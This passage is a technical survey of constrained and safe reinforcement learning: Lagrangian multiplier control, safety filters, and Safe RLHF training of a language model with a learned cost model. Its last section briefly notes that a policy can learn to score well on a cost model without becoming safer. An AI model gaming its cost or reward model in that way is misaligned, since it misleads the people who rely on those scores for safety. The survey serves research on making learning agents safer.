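On DoggoButton1, with cost limits from 50 to 200, a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations and kept returns high. On DoggoGoal2, where the robot walks to goals, a larger K_I also reduced the ordinary method's oscillations but eventually lowered the return. The lower return may come from noise in the measured cost. In a run on DoggoButton1 with K_I = 0.1, this noise swung λ between extremes, so some updates gave almost no weight to reward and others gave almost none to cost. With a proportional term and K_I = 0.001, λ stayed fairly steady and the agent could work on its task at every update.

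Across four tasks, with four runs per setting, adding the proportional term reduced the total excess cost during training when K_I was below 0.1. Derivative control removed the initial overshoot on DoggoButton1 and slowed the cost's approach to the limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to intervene.

The right λ grows with the scale of the rewards, so a controller with unchanged gains takes longer to reach it when every reward is ten times larger. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by scaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. With this correction, learning curves on PointGoal1, a simpler navigation task, were nearly identical for reward scales that differed a hundredfold.

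Damping is harder when several constraints interact. In the *LOCU* (2026) experiments, control of the costs was relatively stable only in a narrow range of gains, including K_I = 0.001. In *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026), the environment changes in slow cycles, which can amplify the loop's own oscillation, much as well-timed pushes make a swing go higher. PID control removed this extra oscillation but not the direct response to the changing environment, and recovered only a fifth to a quarter of what the ordinary method lost.

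### A steady average and safe episodes

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports in an appendix that PID Lagrangian did not perform significantly differently from an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. Both methods used TRPO, a trust-region algorithm that CPO extends to constraints. In the three tasks, a robot arm reached for a target, a point robot drove to a goal near a fixed unsafe area, and a car did the same. The table shows the mean, 90% quantile and 99% quantile of the cost per episode during training.

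| Task | Ordinary Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian | Sauté |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6.44; 12.44; 14.85 | 5.68; 10.02; 10.94 | 4.51; 8.78; 9.12 |
| Point Goal | 19.21; 52; 55.05 | 18.24; 52; 59.78 | 0.19; 0; 0 |
| Car Goal | 16.65; 51; 64.07 | 13.72; 48; 83 | 0.22; 0; 0 |

The result does not directly contradict Stooke and colleagues, whose tasks had random layouts and more complicated robots. On Point Goal, an agent with no constraint had a mean cost of 16.18, lower than either Lagrangian agent's. The multiplier may have had little effect there, and if so, changing its update rule could hardly have mattered. But the comparison does show that PID control does not reliably help on every task.

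On Car Goal, PID control had a lower mean cost than the ordinary method but a higher 99% quantile. One in a hundred of its episodes had a cost of at least 83, about six times the mean of 13.72. Damping the oscillation of λ does not address this gap, because the controller receives only the average cost of each batch. Every batch could average exactly 13.72, leaving no oscillation to correct, while a few episodes still had very high costs. These figures pool episodes from training, so some of the spread may come from early policies, but Tetteh and Fleming found a similar gap in finished policies.

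Sauté tries to limit the cost of each episode by adding the remaining budget to the state. Every cost reduces the budget, and once it is used up, the agent receives a low fixed reward at each step. The policy can therefore become more careful as the budget shrinks. On Car Goal, at least 99% of Sauté's episodes had no cost. The mean cost was still 0.22, so the remaining episodes must have had an average cost of at least 22.

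### A target that moves towards the budget

The ordinary and PID rules aim for the final budget from the first update. If a new agent has a cost of 85 and a budget of 25, the running total grows by 60 per batch before the policy has had time to learn much. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use a target that starts at the agent's present cost and falls smoothly to the budget. For this agent, if its cost is not yet changing, the target at time t is

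r(t) = 25 + 60(1 + ct)e^(−ct),

where c sets the speed. With c = 0.1, the target is about 69 at t = 10, 49 at t = 20 and 27 at t = 50.

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) uses an *observer*, a small calculation that runs alongside training, to estimate how much of the change in cost comes from anything other than λ, such as noise or the policy's own learning. The controller then adjusts λ to offset that part. Combining the equations gives a rule with the same three terms as PID, and with a constant target it reduces to PID. In practice, ADRC therefore differs from PID in its moving target and its choice of gains, which depends partly on how the cost has changed during training.

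According to the abstract, ADRC cuts violations by up to 74%. This matches the result for the best of three gain settings in a sensitivity test with PPO on RacecarGoal, a driving task, where the violation rate during training was 20.43%, compared with 79.25% for PID. With the worst gain, the rate was 69.98%, a reduction of only 12%. The method therefore still needs some tuning, although it is meant to avoid manual adjustment.

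In the main comparison, across two tasks and four learning algorithms, ADRC reduced violation rates by 3% to 42% relative to PID, but the ADRC agents still violated their constraint 29% to 71% of the time during training. For DDPG and TD3 on RacecarGoal, the improvements were smaller than the reported variation between runs. In a test with PPO on the same task, the violation rate was 33% with the full method, 54% without the adjusted observer gain and 65% without the moving target, so the moving target seems to matter most.

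### A separate price for each state

A single multiplier λ penalizes excess cost equally in every state. If the constraint has to hold in every state, the learner needs a multiplier for each one, which a *multiplier network* can provide by taking the state as input and returning λ(s). In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why such networks oscillate more than a single multiplier.

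A neural network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Suppose one update to a multiplier network raises the penalty at a hazard by 1 and, through shared parameters, raises the penalty on a safe path beside it by 0.8. The policy may then avoid the safe path, although nothing dangerous happened there. Multiplier networks are also prone to catastrophic forgetting, because updates for other states can erase the penalty at a hazard that the policy has learned to avoid.

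Jiaming Zhang and colleagues propose ALaM, which changes both the policy's objective and the way the multiplier network learns. It adds a term (ρ/2)F(s)² to the objective, where F(s) is the predicted cost above the tolerance in state s and ρ is a positive weight. The result is an *augmented Lagrangian*. Differentiating the penalty gives the rate at which extra cost is penalized, which is now λ(s) + ρF(s). With λ(s) = 0.5, ρ = 2 and an excess of 0.3, that rate is 1.1 before the multiplier network has changed.

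The augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty weight proportional to the current constraint violation, like the proportional term in PID. *SPPID* (2026) derives a general connection between PID control of multipliers and the augmented Lagrangian. The two remedies for oscillation are therefore closely related, although PID control changes how λ is updated and the augmented Lagrangian changes the objective that the policy optimises.

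ALaM also trains the network by regression. The target for each state is

λ_target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

and the network minimises its squared distance from these targets. A safe state next to a hazard now has its own target, no higher than its present price, which counteracts the spillover. As long as no target is cut off at zero, the first gradient step is in the same direction as in the older method. The benefit comes from taking several steps towards fixed targets, since the later steps can correct the side effects of the first.

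In tests on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each, ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost. PID control and a single augmented multiplier reduced the oscillations but often lowered the return. Replacing regression with the older update made ALaM's training less stable. At high speed, the older network assigned high multipliers to almost the whole floor, while ALaM raised them around obstacles, where a fast car would need more room to brake. Jiaming Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Spoor and colleagues as evidence that PID often does no better than the ordinary method, which agrees with Sootla and colleagues' findings.

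The convergence proof assumes that the network represents every target exactly, so it does not cover the spillover between states that regression is meant to limit. The evidence for this part of the method comes from the experiments.

Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, tested the augmented Lagrangian with a *diffusion policy*, which starts from a random action and refines it in several steps, here by following the gradient of the Lagrangian. Unlike a policy that draws actions from a single bell curve, a diffusion policy can favour passing a hazard on the left or on the right without also favouring the dangerous route between them. But every change in λ changes the gradient that guides the refinement.

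With the standard Lagrangian, λ remained unstable, and the policy repeatedly chose actions with high reward and high cost. With the augmented Lagrangian, the policy reached the safety threshold faster, and λ fell to zero. Adding the augmented Lagrangian to ordinary SAC did not help consistently, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to SAC's Gaussian policy. ALaM succeeded with SAC, but it also used a multiplier network and regression, so the augmented Lagrangian's quadratic penalty alone is probably not enough in many cases.

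### When the safety critic feeds the loop

A safety critic's errors can affect training through the policy update or through λ. Stooke and colleagues adjust λ using measured costs and use a critic only to update the policy. If the critic estimates the cost differences between all actions at half their true size, λ can double to compensate. But if it rates a dangerous action as safer than the alternative, a higher λ pushes the policy further toward the dangerous action.

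ALaM needs the excess cost in each state, which a batch average cannot provide, so it uses critics for λ as well, and this makes critic bias more serious. If a critic's estimate is always 10 too low and the budget is 25, the loop can settle at an estimated cost of 25 and a true cost of 35. Changing the PID gains would not remove the violation, because the controller's input would already be at the target. This is a realistic concern because Gao and colleagues found that critics underestimate measured costs. To reduce the risk, ALaM uses the higher of two critics' estimates.

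A slow critic can also undo the damping. In the toy case, suppose λ depends on an estimate of x that moves a tenth of the way towards the true value at each step. Without a proportional term, the oscillation eventually grows about 13-fold every 100 steps, compared with 1.64-fold when the learner knows x exactly. Adding a proportional term of gain 1 that uses the same estimate brings the growth back to 1.64-fold, so the oscillation still doesn't die out. Although the controller responds to the estimate immediately, the estimate reflects an earlier policy.

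Cheng and colleagues observe that inaccurate cost estimates can make the multiplier λ fluctuate or drift, especially early in training, when λ is small and the critic has little data. They average the estimates of several critics, which reduces random errors but not errors the critics share.

### Sparse costs and near-zero budgets

Instability becomes harder to correct when the budget is close to zero. Suppose an agent has an average cost of 50 for its first 20 updates and then incurs no cost. With a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 25, λ rises by 5 and needs another 20 updates to return to its starting value. With a budget of 0.1, λ rises by about 10 but then falls by only 0.001 per update, so it needs nearly 10,000 updates to return. With a budget of zero, λ never falls, because the cost cannot be below the budget.

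Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026), in *SB-TRPO*, point out that PID methods reduce oscillations when the cost can overshoot its target, but a cost that is never negative cannot fall below a target of zero. They also argue that agents have trouble recovering from high penalties when costs are sparse or binary. An agent that stands still has no accidents, so its data contain little information about which useful actions are safe.

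Sparse costs also make the controller's input noisy. If a failure costs 1 and happens in 1% of episodes, about 82% of batches of 20 episodes contain no failure. The others have a measured failure rate of at least 5%. With a budget of 1%, λ would drift down after most batches and jump after one with a failure, even if the policy never changed. A stronger proportional or derivative term would amplify these jumps. Larger batches or smoothing would reduce them but delay the response to a real increase in the failure rate.

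Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), an algorithm by Kanwar and colleagues, balances reward and cost without a multiplier. At each update, it computes the step that would most increase reward and the step that would most reduce cost, both within a trust region. It then mixes them, giving the reward step as much weight as possible while achieving a fixed fraction β of the largest predicted cost reduction. For example, if β is 0.75, the cost step would lower cost by 2 and the reward step would raise cost by 1, the mixture must lower cost by 1.5, so the cost step gets a weight of 5/6 and the reward step 1/6.

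With β = 1, the update is the same as CPO's, which aims only to reduce cost whenever it cannot meet the budget. Kanwar and colleagues found that CPO tended to get stuck with cautious policies that did not complete the task, because every route to a better policy temporarily raised the cost. A smaller β lets the agent keep learning the task while its cost falls. They report that SB-TRPO gave the best balance of safety and task performance on a set of Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

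Without λ, the algorithm has no running total that keeps penalties high, but it still depends on estimates of how each step would change the cost. Its guarantee of lower cost applies to sufficiently small steps along the true gradient, so errors in the critic can result in a more dangerous policy, as they can with CPO.

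## Experiments on mismatches between the safety model and the learner

A safety filter can assess every action correctly and still disrupt training if the learner stores the wrong action with the outcome. Suppose the policy outputs an action of 0.9 and a closed-form correction like that of Dalal and colleagues reduces it to 0.4. The reward, cost and next state then result from 0.4, not 0.9. Whether the learner should store 0.9 or 0.4 depends on how it uses the data.

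### Proposed and executed actions

*On-policy* algorithms such as PPO learn only from data that the current policy has just produced. The policy usually draws each action from a bell curve, here with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The update makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse. This calculation is correct only if the stored action was drawn from that bell curve. The executed action, 0.4, was not drawn from it and lies five standard deviations below the mean, where the curve is about 270,000 times lower than at its peak.

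An action pushes the mean in proportion to (a − μ)/σ², which is −50 for an action of 0.4 and about ±10 for a typical draw. If the outcome was worse than expected, the update pushes the mean away from 0.4, so the policy proposes even larger actions that the filter has to correct. PPO limits the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one round of updates, but this safeguard does not work as intended here. Moving the mean from 0.9 to 0.89 hardly affects the probability of 0.9, but it raises that of 0.4 by 64%.

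On-policy methods therefore store the proposed action and treat the filter as part of the environment, where proposing 0.9 has the effect of 0.4.

*Off-policy* algorithms such as SAC can also learn from actions that the current policy did not choose. They can store the executed action, so the critic learns the value of executing 0.4, or the proposed action, so it learns the value of proposing 0.9 to the filter. The rest of the update has to follow the same convention. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner stores both actions and trains the critic on the executed one. For the Bellman target, it samples the next action from the policy and passes it through the filter before the critic evaluates it. Otherwise, the target could depend on an action that the filter always blocks and the critic has no data on.

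### Replacement, projection and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) benchmarks three ways of keeping actions safe. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, chosen at random in the main comparison. *Projection* swaps it for the nearest safe action. *Masking* lets the policy choose only from safe actions. The researchers calculated the safe actions from known equations of motion with bounded disturbances, so the results show the effect of how the safe actions are enforced, without the errors of a learned safety model.

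The experiments covered five algorithms, each trained ten times, on two tasks: balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. All three methods prevented every violation, while the unfiltered agents still committed some after training converged. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least. Masking may have done worse because its simple implementation could represent the safe actions only as a box centred on the middle of the action range, which excluded some safe actions.

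Krasowski and colleagues also varied which action the learner stored. With both replacement and projection, agents performed best when they stored the proposed action and received a penalty whenever the filter intervened. They performed better than the average of the unfiltered agents. Storing the executed action helped with projection but reduced performance with replacement. These averages combine on-policy and off-policy algorithms, so they don't show whether executed actions suit off-policy learning better, as the theory suggests. Without a penalty, storing the proposed action worked much worse with projection than with replacement.

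### When many proposals have the same effect

The weakness of projection probably comes from mapping different unsafe actions to the same safe one. If the limit is 0.4, a filter that picks the nearest safe action turns 0.5, 0.9 and 1 all into 0.4. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. A critic that accurately values proposed actions gives all three the same value, so its slope there is zero. TD3 improves a policy that returns a single action by following the critic's slope, so it gets no signal to move that action away from 0.9, even if the best action is 0.2.

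A designer can instead make the filter the last layer of the policy, so that the learner calculates how the executed action changes with the proposed one. This avoids the flat critic, but the learner still gets no signal, because the filter also changes a slightly smaller proposal to 0.4. When the action has several components, the signal disappears only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set.

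Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the safety filter is part of the environment or part of the policy. For algorithms with a stochastic policy and a critic that evaluates only states, the updates are also identical. They differ for TD3. With the filter in the policy, the gradient through the filter is exactly zero wherever its output doesn't change with the proposed action. With the filter in the environment, TD3 relies on a neural critic, which is never perfectly flat, so its errors can leave a useful slope. In experiments with seven training runs per task, TD3 did clearly better with the filter in the environment on three of four tasks (stabilising a quadrotor, steering past obstacles and managing a building's energy use). Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge.

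The usual remedy is a penalty of w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. In the example, the penalty is 0.25w for a proposed action of 0.9 and falls to zero at 0.4, which restores a slope towards the safe range. With the filter in the policy, penalties or similar terms improved TD3 on all four tasks. The best of these versions matched or beat the penalised version with the filter in the environment, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

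A penalty can also reduce the return. On the pendulum, a large w reduced it considerably when the filter was part of the environment. On the obstacle task, where the shortest route runs close to the obstacles, every remedy slightly reduced the return of A2C, which uses a stochastic policy.

### A drone trained with a filter

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested how much an agent gains from training with the safety filter it will have when deployed. They trained a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, to fly a figure of eight. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so following the path exactly would break the limits. Their filter used a model of the drone to plan 20 steps ahead and changed an action only if that action would leave it without a safe plan.

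The researchers made three changes to ordinary PPO training. They filtered the actions during training, subtracted α times the squared size of each correction from the reward, and started episodes only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan. For comparison, they trained agents without a filter, some with a penalty β for each violation. They trained each agent five times, and the highest possible return was 250. The table shows average results. Jerkiness is measured by how fast the rotor commands change when the filter is on.

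| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Jerkiness with filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| All three changes, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
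| All three changes, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter to an agent that had never trained with it reduced return by 22 points, and training with the filter recovered up to 14 of them. An agent trained only with a penalty for violations recovered 10, and the 4-point difference is smaller than the standard deviations of about 14. The filter had a much clearer effect on violations during training, leaving only a few. These were possible because the researchers had softened the filter's limits so that it could always find a solution.

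The filtered agent with α = 1 needed about 40% as many steps to pass a return of 200 as the unfiltered agent without a penalty. Each step took about five times as long to compute, so the filtered agent needed roughly twice the computing time in simulation. Fewer steps would matter more on a physical robot, where steps are slow and crashes are expensive.

With a small penalty (α = 0.1 or 1), the agent became dependent on the filter. Without it, the agent's return fell from 212.6 to 11.2 at α = 0.1 and from 214.1 to 31.2 at α = 1. A small penalty does little to reduce the unsafe actions the policy proposes, because the filter turns them into good ones. With α = 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but it varied much more without it. Every agent, including those trained with high penalties, violated the limits once the filter was off.

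Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew a real Crazyflie, using policies trained in a more detailed simulation. Over five flights per policy, the average return out of a possible 375 was 263.5 for the agent trained with neither filter nor penalty, 311.7 for the agent trained with a penalty (β = 1) and 316.1 for the filtered agent (α = 1). The penalised agent flew more smoothly than the filtered one. As in the simulation, a simple penalty for violations produced most of the improvement in return.

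A policy that will run without a filter needs a different method of training. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) presents one that alternates between copying demonstrations and moving the policy's actions towards the nearest safe ones. On a simulated racing task, it reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 15% to 1% with no filter in use. This may be enough for some purposes, but the method does not guarantee safety.

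### Whether a filter limits the final policy

Researchers have often blamed filters for worse performance. A policy that doesn't account for its filter may repeatedly choose actions that would cross a limit, and the filter then makes the rapid, jerky corrections known as *chattering*. Several earlier papers also suggest that strict safety during training interferes with learning and lowers the return an agent can eventually reach.

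*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter can avoid the second drawback. The proof covers tasks in which failure must never happen. The *maximal safe set* contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A *perfect filter* keeps the system in this set and changes an action only if that action would take the system out of it.

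The main step of the proof is to show that the highest achievable return in the filtered environment equals the return of the best safe policy. The agent executes only safe actions in the filtered environment, so it cannot get a higher return than the best safe policy. The filter never changes that policy's actions, so its return is the same with or without the filter. A policy within ε of the highest return in the filtered environment is therefore also within ε of the best safe policy's return, provided the same filter stays in place when the policy is used.

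The theorem assumes that

- a perfect filter exists and doesn't change over time;
- every training episode starts inside the maximal safe set;
- the environment's dynamics and rewards stay the same, and the rewards are bounded.

If a learned filter lets an unsafe action through, the safety guarantee fails. If it blocks safe actions, the agent may lose reward that further training cannot recover. For example, a filter that stops a car a metre from every pillar, when half a metre would be enough, may block the only short route to the goal. A filter that is still learning also violates the assumption that the filter is fixed.

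The theorem also applies only when failure is forbidden entirely. If the constraint is instead a budget on expected cost, a filter that blocks every risky action can rule out the best policy, as in the ProSh example.

The proof is consistent with Markgraf and colleagues' results. It shows that a good policy exists in the filtered environment and that any algorithm that converges to the optimum there will find it. An algorithm that follows the critic's slope may stop before the optimum if the critic is flat. The theorem also doesn't establish how fast an algorithm learns, and the optimal policy may still chatter if jerky movements don't reduce the reward.

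Oh and colleagues tested two learned filters on Safety-Gymnasium's car, with fixed walls and obstacles and five training runs per method. One filter compared a learned safety value with a threshold. It allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or an unfiltered SAC agent had. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a learned backup policy, and accepted the action only if the car came safely to a stop. It had no violations. This second filter can correct for a poor backup policy by rejecting more actions, but it needs an accurate simulator while the agent acts.

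Both filtered agents achieved returns at least as high as the other agents did. On the task of circling inside walls, the agent with the simulation-based filter learned faster than unfiltered SAC and reached a higher final return. Since a filter can only remove actions, the advantage must come from easier learning or from the baseline's rule that a violation ends the episode.

### FAITH: learning the filter and the policy together

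*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains the safety critic, the filter and the policy at the same time. The critic, Q_h, estimates the worst harm that will occur after an action if the agent then behaves as safely as possible. Harm is negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones, so an estimate of at most zero means the agent can still avoid a violation. A backup policy learns to choose the actions with the lowest estimates and supplies the next action for the critic's training target.

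The filter is a neural network that receives the state and a proposed action and returns the action to execute. It learns by minimising

(executed − proposed)² + λ · max(0, Q_h(s, executed) + δ),

where δ is a safety margin and λ rises during training. If the proposal is safe, the best correction is none. If no action is safe, the second term pushes the filter towards the least harmful one. With perfect minimisation, the predicted harm then exceeds the lowest possible value by at most D²/λ, where D is the width of the action range. For actions between −1 and 1 and λ = 100, that is 0.04.

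PPO trains the task policy on proposed actions and the ordinary reward, with the filter fixed during each policy update. The critic, the backup policy and the filter learn from a large store of past data, which keeps examples of danger available after the policy has improved. On some trajectories, the backup policy takes over at random to give the critic data on the backup policy's actions. PPO does not use these trajectories.

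On Safety Gym's car-circling task, Songyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a policy while its safety filter was still changing, and they report an average return of 19.2 and no unsafe episodes over three training runs. When they trained the policy without the filter and added it afterwards, the return dropped to 9.0, with a standard deviation of 5.2, and 1.6% of episodes were unsafe. Training a new policy with the finished filter gave a return of 18.5 and no unsafe episodes. The changing filter therefore seems to have done little harm here, even though the optimality theorem assumes a fixed one. For each run, the researchers chose the safest of three late versions of the policy, so the figures may be better than a randomly chosen version would give.

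FAITH was also tested on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without entering protected areas. With FAITH, the robot stayed out in 99.95% of episodes, compared with 80.4% without a filter, and kept 97% of the return. A simpler filter, which modeled the robot as a single moving point, reached 99.7% with almost the same return. When the robot received a strong push, FAITH kept it out in 85.5% of episodes, and the best simpler filter in 84.5%. FAITH's return was lower because the robot sometimes let itself fall away from the protected area.

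Songyuan Zhang and colleagues state that the learned system has no formal guarantee, since the filter only approximates the perfect one in the theorem.

### Budgets and critics in different units

The numbers that pass between a safety model and a learner can also disagree. Suppose the car's budget is 25 hazard steps per 1,000-step episode, and the learner compares it with a critic trained at γ = 0.99. If the car spends a constant share q of its time in hazards, the measured cost is 1,000q, but the critic's estimate at the start is

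q(1 + γ + γ² + …) ≈ q/(1 − γ) = 100q.

The learner accepts the policy as long as 100q is at most 25. This allows q to reach 0.25, or about 250 hazard steps per episode, which is ten times the intended budget. A car with 100 hazard steps per episode would have an estimated cost of 10, so λ would keep falling even though the car was at four times its budget. This could happen even with a perfectly accurate critic, so neither more data nor a larger network would help.

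For evenly spread costs, the matching discounted budget is 2.5. The conversion depends on γ. With γ = 0.995, an unconverted budget of 25 would allow about 125 hazard steps instead of 250. The conversion also depends on when the costs occur. Twenty-five hazard steps in a row add about 22 to the discounted cost at the start of an episode, but only 0.15 if they begin at step 500. Adjusting λ with the measured, undiscounted cost, as Stooke and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

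As with SQRL's filter, discounting can also hide harm that lies far enough ahead. FAITH's critic learns from the target

y = (1 − γ_h)h(s) + γ_h max(h(s), Q_h(s′, a′)),

where h(s) is the present harm and γ_h is a discount factor. Suppose the harm is −1 now and stays there until an unavoidable violation with a harm of 0.5. The estimate n steps before the violation is −1 + 1.5γ_hⁿ. With γ_h = 0.99, it is positive up to 40 steps ahead and negative from 41, so a filter with no margin would accept an action that leads to certain harm 41 steps later. At 50 decisions per second, that is a warning of 0.8 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that discounting can make the critic differ from the true worst harm.

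### Scale and sign

The effect of a correction penalty's weight, α, depends on the units of the action. The real Crazyflie's commands were tilt angles of up to 0.25 radians. If a policy outputs the same range scaled to −1 to 1, a correction of 0.25 radians becomes 1, and the squared penalty is 16 times larger. In the simulated flights, raising α from 1 to 10 increased the return without the filter from 31.2 to 210.7. Copying α from one program to another without checking the units could therefore determine whether an agent becomes dependent on its filter.

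FAITH's λ similarly converts harm into squared action units. In a small test where a moving point had to brake before a boundary, reducing the final λ to a quarter of its value lowered the share of safe episodes from 100% to 0.01%. On the car task, the same change lowered it only to 95%. Expressing harm in different units would have the same effect as changing λ.

Krasowski and colleagues implement continuous masking by rescaling every action to fit the safe range. If that range is −0.5 to 0.5, a proposed action of 0.9 becomes 0.45, and if it is −0.2 to 0.2, the same proposal becomes 0.18. Rescaling changes even safe proposals, so they warn against storing the executed value as the policy's action.

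Closely related papers use different sign conventions. Oh and colleagues define failure as a *negative* safety margin, while unsafe states in FAITH have *positive* harm. A car 0.3 metres from a wall would have a value of 0.3 under the first convention and −0.3 under the second. A filter built for FAITH's convention but given values in the other would reject safe actions and accept dangerous ones, an error that should show up quickly.

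### The end of an episode

Many environments end an episode at the first violation. This discourages violations only if the agent expects positive rewards from continuing, as Oh and colleagues' unfiltered SAC agent did. If the reward is instead −1 per step and γ is 0.99, the agent has an incentive to crash, because continuing for another 500 steps gives a discounted return of about −99 and a crash that ends the episode gives 0.

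Stopping early also changes what a cost budget means. If each violation costs 1 and ends the episode, an episode's total cost cannot exceed 1, so a budget of 25 has no effect. The budget then has to be set as a probability of failure, as in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' experiments.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that ending episodes at violations prevented unfiltered agents from learning the figure of eight, and they left this early stopping out of their comparison. Without it, the agent with β = 0 violated the constraints in 83% of its training steps, so early stopping would probably have ended most episodes before the agent had learned much.

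A time limit requires different treatment from a true ending. If an episode stops after 1,000 steps while the car is speeding towards a hazard, a learner that treats the stop as a true ending records no future cost, and the critic learns that the approach was safe. If the car would keep driving in real use, the Bellman target should still include the estimated cost of the next state.

### Delayed and rescaled observations

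A filter may also act on sensor data that is accurate but out of date. On the physical humanoid that ran FAITH, the lidar scanned the surroundings 10 times per second, while the controller chose actions 50 times per second, reusing each scan until the next one arrived. If the robot moves at 1 metre per second, it travels 8 centimetres between the first and last decisions based on the same scan, not counting any processing delay. The filter's margin has to cover that distance. Songyuan Zhang and colleagues converted the scans to the format used in simulation, which records the nearest obstacle in each of 64 directions, but they did not measure the effects of sensor noise, control latency or communication delay.

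The safety model and the learner may use the same observation format but scale the numbers differently. Learning programs often subtract a running average from each observation and divide by a running standard deviation, both of which change as the agent explores. Suppose a safety critic was trained when the average distance to an obstacle was 2 metres, with a standard deviation of 1. A distance of 1 metre was then −1. If the average later becomes 3 and the standard deviation 0.5, the same distance becomes −4, which corresponds to −2 metres on the critic's original scale. The critic would still pass a test on its original data because its weights have not changed. A designer can prevent this mismatch by saving the original average and standard deviation with the safety model and using them to scale its observations, whatever scaling the policy uses.

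## Language-model experiments with learned cost models

A language model that answers questions is also a policy. Its state is the prompt and the text it has written so far, and each action adds one *token*, a word or part of a word. No simulator returns a cost for a harmful answer, so people judge answers, and a cost model trained on their judgements supplies the cost while the language model is trained. Checking the cost model is slow because people, or another model in their place, have to evaluate the answers.

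Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model with a learned reward that reflects which replies people prefer. If annotators give only one overall preference, they have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two judgements. Annotators first marked each reply as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, financial crime and violations of privacy. They then ranked the replies to each prompt twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. A detailed answer to a request for criminal advice could rank first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness.

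Annotators agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single combined preference. Training on the combined preferences made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

### A cost model with a meaningful zero

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave every comparison unchanged, but the cost budget depends on which scores count as harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore trained their cost model C on the safe and unsafe labels as well. For a pair in which y_w is the more harmful reply and y_l the less harmful one, the loss is

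−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l C(y_l)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and s is +1 for a reply labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term pushes the more harmful reply's score above the other's. The label terms push unsafe replies above zero and safe ones below it.

If an unsafe reply scores 2 and a safe one scores −1, the loss is about 0.49. Adding 3 to both scores leaves the comparison term unchanged, but the safe reply's score becomes positive, which wrongly classifies it as unsafe, and the loss rises to 2.18.

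PPO trains the language model to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost within a limit, which Dai and colleagues set at 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The last token of a reply carries the cost for the whole reply, and every earlier token has a cost of zero. If one sentence in a long reply is harmful, PPO has only a single number for estimating which tokens to discourage.

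The multiplier follows the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ_C,

where J_C is a running average of the cost minus the limit. Using the logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes a small λ slow to rise. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 above the limit, one update raises λ from 1 to about 1.083, but from 0.1 to only about 0.1008. If λ has become very small during a long safe period, it will therefore react slowly when harmful replies return.

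### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that follows instructions but readily gives harmful answers. In each round, they collected replies from the current model, had annotators label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. Before the second and third rounds, they also tried to make the latest model produce harmful replies, which is called *red-teaming*, and added the prompts that worked to their prompt set.

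According to human labels, the share of harmful replies on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges and GPT-4 also preferred the final model's replies for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The human judgements matter more than the cost model's scores, because a policy can learn to score well on the cost model without becoming safer. Because of the error-regret mismatch, a low test error does not rule this out. The evaluation set came from the same research team and included a tenth of the red-team prompts from each phase, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

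The first cost model correctly classified 95.62% of its test replies as safe or unsafe, compared with 84.54% for the second and 85.88% for the third. Distribution shift may explain part of the drop in accuracy, since each new policy produced different replies. Some were harder to classify, such as a refusal whose explanation contained the harmful information.

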